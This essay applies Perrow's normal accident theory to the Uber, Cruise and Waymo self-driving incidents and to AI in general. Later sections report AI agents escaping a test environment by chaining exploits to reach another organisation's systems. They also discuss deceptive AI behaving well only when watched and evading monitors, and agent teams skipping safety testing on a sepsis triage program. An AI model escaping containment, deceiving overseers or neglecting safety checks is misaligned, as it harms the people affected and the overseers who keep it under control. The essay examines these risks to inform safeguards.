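People who see the Tempe crash as a normal accident can argue that the driver's inattention resulted from the system's design. On this view, Uber gave her a job that people cannot do well, so replacing her with someone more conscientious would only have postponed the accident. Research supports much of this argument. Psychologists have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and the NTSB concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

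But the argument is weaker for this driver than it seems. A general tendency to look away does not explain why she would stream a television programme for an entire trip, if she was watching it. The NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but it also calls her longest look away a clear case of deliberate distraction. Complacency also develops most readily around machines that rarely fail, and press reports suggest that Uber's cars needed human help every few miles. Her own experience may have been different, since the car had been driving without a problem for 19 minutes on a route she knew well. Nobody has published the intervention rate for her 73 trips.

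Even if her inattention was entirely structural, Uber could have anticipated it, which counts against calling the crash a normal accident. Researchers had been describing the problem since at least 1983. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Uber itself caught 18 backup drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber did anticipate inattention, since it banned phones and told drivers to keep their hands near the wheel to stay alert, but it did little to find out whether these precautions worked.

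Perrow's supporters could reply that every remedy adds another part that can fail, as the reset timer did in San Antonio. This is true, but the timer only failed to help and did not make the crash more likely in any hidden way. A stronger reply is that drivers may rely on the monitor and look away until it beeps, much as NASA's managers relied on Challenger's second seal. Designers can test for that before they put a car on the road.

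Backup drivers' complacency comes more from the job than from their character. But a company that relies on one unsupervised person to catch rare failures is taking a calculated risk.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her first example is Three Mile Island. Perrow concluded that the causes lay in the whole system, and Elish asks why the public blamed the operators anyway. The operators had been misled by instruments they had not designed, but within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident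 would have been minor "except for human failures".

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges, although the NTSB had found that Uber's poor oversight contributed to her distraction.

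Elish's concept fits this outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez partly responsible because she controlled where she looked, even though she had no control over the software, the disabled brakes or the decision to have her work alone. She was a moral crumple zone because she alone answered in a criminal court for a death to which her employer's decisions had also contributed. Prosecutors may have charged only her because it is easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime.

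Private owners can end up in the same position. Krikorian applies Elish's term to his own crash. His Tesla had driven for three years without an accident, but his name went on the insurance report. He points out that carmakers hold detailed records of what the driver did, and that after the Mountain View crash Tesla publicly noted that the driver had taken no action. Courts have begun to divide the blame differently. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a death involving its driver assistance and awarded $243 million. Companies can also accept liability voluntarily. In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for damage caused by its self-parking feature. Companies have a stronger reason to design against driver complacency when they bear these costs themselves.

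## Does the theory hold for driverless fleets and for general AI?

A driverless car has no backup driver, so it relies on its software and on remote staff. This arrangement failed badly in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull out of the traffic lane. She survived with severe injuries.

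### The Cruise crash

The woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact sent her into the robotaxi's lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
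| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software sends the command to brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see it already moving |
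| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The pullover was a safety feature that Cruise had programmed to move the car out of the traffic lane after a side impact, and the software had wrongly recorded one. The woman's legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have added the rule because people had complained for months about its cars blocking the streets. If so, Cruise solved one problem in a way that created another, much as the builders of the Fermi reactor did with their piece of zirconium. A different safeguard limited the harm by stopping the car early because its wheels were slipping. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

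The dragging is a better candidate for a normal accident than the Tempe crash because several design weaknesses had to combine. The software lost track of the woman, misjudged the impact and moved without waiting for advice. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that nobody had planned for it. The software acted on a false reading, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they trusted the lamp, and left the remote staff no time to correct the error.

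But Koopman argues that it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into another lane. Cruise's engineers only had to decide what a car should do when it may have just hit a person, which did not require predicting this exact sequence. They could also have loosened the coupling, because a stopped car can usually wait. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it stayed in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, and the student had only minor injuries. The Cruise crash therefore supports Perrow's claim that safeguards can cause harm, but not his claim that such accidents are inevitable.

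### Coupling across a fleet

Two driverless cars on opposite sides of a city have no physical connection, but they usually run the same software and rely on the same remote staff. A fault in the software or a problem with the remote staff can affect the whole fleet, which makes it a common-mode failure.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has had this problem with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped, but some set off again too early, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling, according to a message to the company from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 but refused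 to suspend service, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Shared software should also make repairs easier, because a company can correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo said it updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. But on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix did not end the problem, but it may still have helped, since Waymo may have driven more miles and people may have reported more violations. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents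 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

Remote staff can introduce errors of their own. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question about it to a remote agent in Michigan. The NTSB found that the agent wrongly answered "No". That answer overrode the software's decision to stop, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

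An outside event can also disable many cars together. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because the traffic lights were out, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Dark traffic lights are foreseeable, so this was not a normal accident in the strict sense. But testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal what happens when a whole fleet stops. Remote staff could also become a bottleneck, because a team large enough for an ordinary day may be too small when hundreds of cars need help at once.

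### Why a low crash rate does not settle the question

Waymo's cars nonetheless seem to crash much less than human drivers. In 2025 the company's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The miles driven are too few to show much about deaths, because American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every road death.

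A low rate does not refute Perrow's theory, because he expected normal accidents to be rare. An average rate also does not show whether failures cluster. Suppose that each of 2,895 cars has a 1 in 2,895 chance of failing on any given day. If the cars fail independently, an average of one fails each day, and ten almost never fail on the same day. If a shared fault strikes every car at once, all 2,895 fail on the same day, about once every eight years on average. The long-run failure rate is the same in both cases. Real fleets fall in between, since a shared fault still needs a trigger, such as a school bus or a power cut.

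Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus. But crash rates matter a great deal in deciding what to do. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, the possibility of a fleet-wide failure is a reason to design against one rather than go back to human drivers.

### Maas's case for "normal AI accidents"

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas extended Perrow's theory to AI in general. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), he argues that many AI systems have both properties that Perrow considered dangerous.

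AI systems are complex because their workings are opaque. Engineers cannot fully predict how a machine-learning system will respond to every real situation, or simulate all of those situations in testing. When something goes wrong, the cause could be a sensor, biased training data, a malicious input or something else. Many AI systems are also tightly coupled because they act quickly and connect to other systems. In high-frequency trading or cyber conflict, an error can spread before a human supervisor has time to react.

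Maas also extends Perrow's point about safeguards to monitoring software and automatic tripwires, which can make operators too trusting. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them. Maas attributes this partly to crews approving the system's incorrect requests out of habit.

The argument has two exceptions. The first is decisions that people carry out slowly or can reverse. A biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences can do serious harm, but officials have time to check its output before acting. The second is fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and so has a reason to share lessons. Maas thinks neither exception holds in military or other competitive settings, where speed is an advantage and opponents try to make each other's systems fail.

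The Cruise crash casts doubt on the second exception. Transport companies may all want safety, but they also compete for customers and permits. After the crash, Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and it left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

Maas warns that familiar accidents with factory robots and self-driving cars are misleading examples because they lead regulators to picture one machine failing in one place, and so to underestimate how often networked AI systems might fail and how far the damage might spread. That picture fits the Tempe car well but today's fleets less well. A fleet with common software and shared remote staff is itself a networked AI system, though its effects mostly stay on the road.

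Maas goes too far in saying that emerging AI systems meet "all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents, since the paper's own exceptions show that many do not. The paper also compares AI unfavourably with nuclear power without measuring the complexity or coupling of either. It makes a strong case for examining fast, connected systems, but not for expecting normal accidents from AI in general.

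### Where the analogy breaks down

A car crash happens at a particular time and place, and investigators can reconstruct it, but an AI failure may leave no such trace. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US model for allocating extra care to high-risk patients that used healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The harm was spread across many decisions that looked ordinary, and no event like a collision alerted anyone. Maas adds that operators of some AI systems may not know what a near miss looks like, in which case they cannot learn from one.

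Crashes are not always fully visible, though. California officials apparently failed to notice the dragging when Cruise first showed them the full video, and Cruise's staff did not mention it. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise said this omission was part of the reason. Investigators could eventually recover the facts because the car had recorded them. AI developers can keep similar records, but they have to decide in advance what to log.

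A deeper problem is that Perrow's theory concerns interactions that nobody intended, whereas some AI risks come from a system that pursues the wrong goal or deceives its overseers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies these risks as misalignment and treats accidents separately, as something that makes every kind of risk worse. The distinction matters for safeguards because a deceptive AI system, unlike a faulty valve, might behave well only while someone is watching it. Adding a second monitor helps little if the system can evade both in the same way.

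*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation escaped their test environment by chaining together several software exploits, and compromised another organisation's live systems. The agents found separate weaknesses and combined them, whereas the separate failures at Three Mile Island coincided by chance. Engineers who assume that such a combination is improbable will badly underestimate the risk from a system that can search for it. Perrow's theory may help to explain why the safeguards did not contain the agents, but not why the agents tried to escape.

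Coupling also depends on how people use a model. The same language model is loosely coupled when it drafts a letter for someone to check and tightly coupled when it can change a live computer network without approval. General AI therefore has no fixed place on Perrow's chart. Leveson and her colleagues raised the same objection to Perrow's scores for entire industries, and it applies more strongly to general AI because one model can have thousands of uses.

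Citing Perrow proves little by itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept his theory as a basis for studying organisations that use AI, but they note that applying it to a particular deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". An analyst has to say which parts affect each other, how quickly, and why the existing safeguards would not stop the resulting sequence of failures.

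### Applying the theory to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues apply Perrow's ideas to the companies that build AI instead of to the models, and combine them with Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for how an organisation comes to accept a dangerous practice because nothing bad has happened yet. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same pressures as NASA did. The developers compete to release products quickly and treat past releases without a disaster as evidence of safety. Their safety staff may lack the power to stop a launch, and outside regulators depend on the developers for expertise.

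This analysis avoids the problem of deceptive AI, because a company can ignore warnings whatever the cause of the danger. But it only partly supports Perrow. If managers gradually learn to tolerate a known hazard, someone could have anticipated the resulting accident. Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow, but they reject the view that disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger arose from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards and did not act. The same objection counts against calling the Tempe crash a normal accident.

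The evidence from past disasters also leaves out the many companies that work under commercial pressure without having a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented failures and acknowledge that these cannot show how often the same pressures end in disaster.

### What happens when AI agents work together

Experiments can supply some of the missing detail about interactions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine built from the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models.

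In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With $500 for each of the others, the average came to at least $1,445.

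Teams of agents usually made less safe choices than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A test of one agent, or of one team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how other teams will behave.

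Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, but in the news task they consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

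The study supports Perrow's view that a system can be unsafe even if its parts behave acceptably on their own. It also supports his scepticism about backups, because having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. However, the experiment did not vary the speed or tightness of the coupling. The failure was also not especially hard to understand, because the agents kept to their assigned jobs and none looked after the system as a whole, much as Uber had no dedicated safety manager.

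The remedy was also fairly simple: the researchers had the manager write a safety specification and give one agent the authority to fix problems anywhere in the program. This made most teams about as safe as the single agent, or safer. It worked only partly for one model on the news task, and nobody has yet tested it on other companies' models. Still, the problem was not inevitable if clearly assigning responsibility removes most of it.

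### Which remedies transfer

Perrow's advice to loosen coupling applies well to both driverless fleets and general AI. Cruise could have required approval from remote staff before a car moved after hitting someone, and an AI developer can require a person's approval before an agent takes an action that is hard to undo. Waiting for approval takes time, so it makes most sense for rare and serious actions. A company can also release new software first to a small part of its fleet, or to a few users, which gives it a chance to find a shared fault while the damage is still limited.

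Maas recommends using varied AI designs so that one fault does not disable everything. This reduces common-mode failures, but each additional design needs its own testing and can interact with the others in new ways. Varied designs are probably most useful for monitors, since a monitor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same mistakes.

Barkett and colleagues want an independent body, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate AI incidents, along with anonymous reporting of smaller problems. The Tempe investigation shows the value of such a body, because without it outsiders would know much less about the discarded path history or the one-second braking delay. Anonymous reports from staff may be even more important for AI failures that leave no wreckage, because an investigator first has to learn that something happened.

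Circuit breakers are harder to transfer to AI. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall sharply, so that people have time to work out what is happening. An AI developer could suspend an agent that starts behaving unusually, but this helps only if the halted state is safe. Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut and blocked the streets, and Cruise's car dragged a woman because its designers did not want it to stay where it had stopped. Suspending an AI agent that manages a power grid or a hospital's records could also be unsafe, so before deploying it, its designers would need to arrange for a person or another system to take over.
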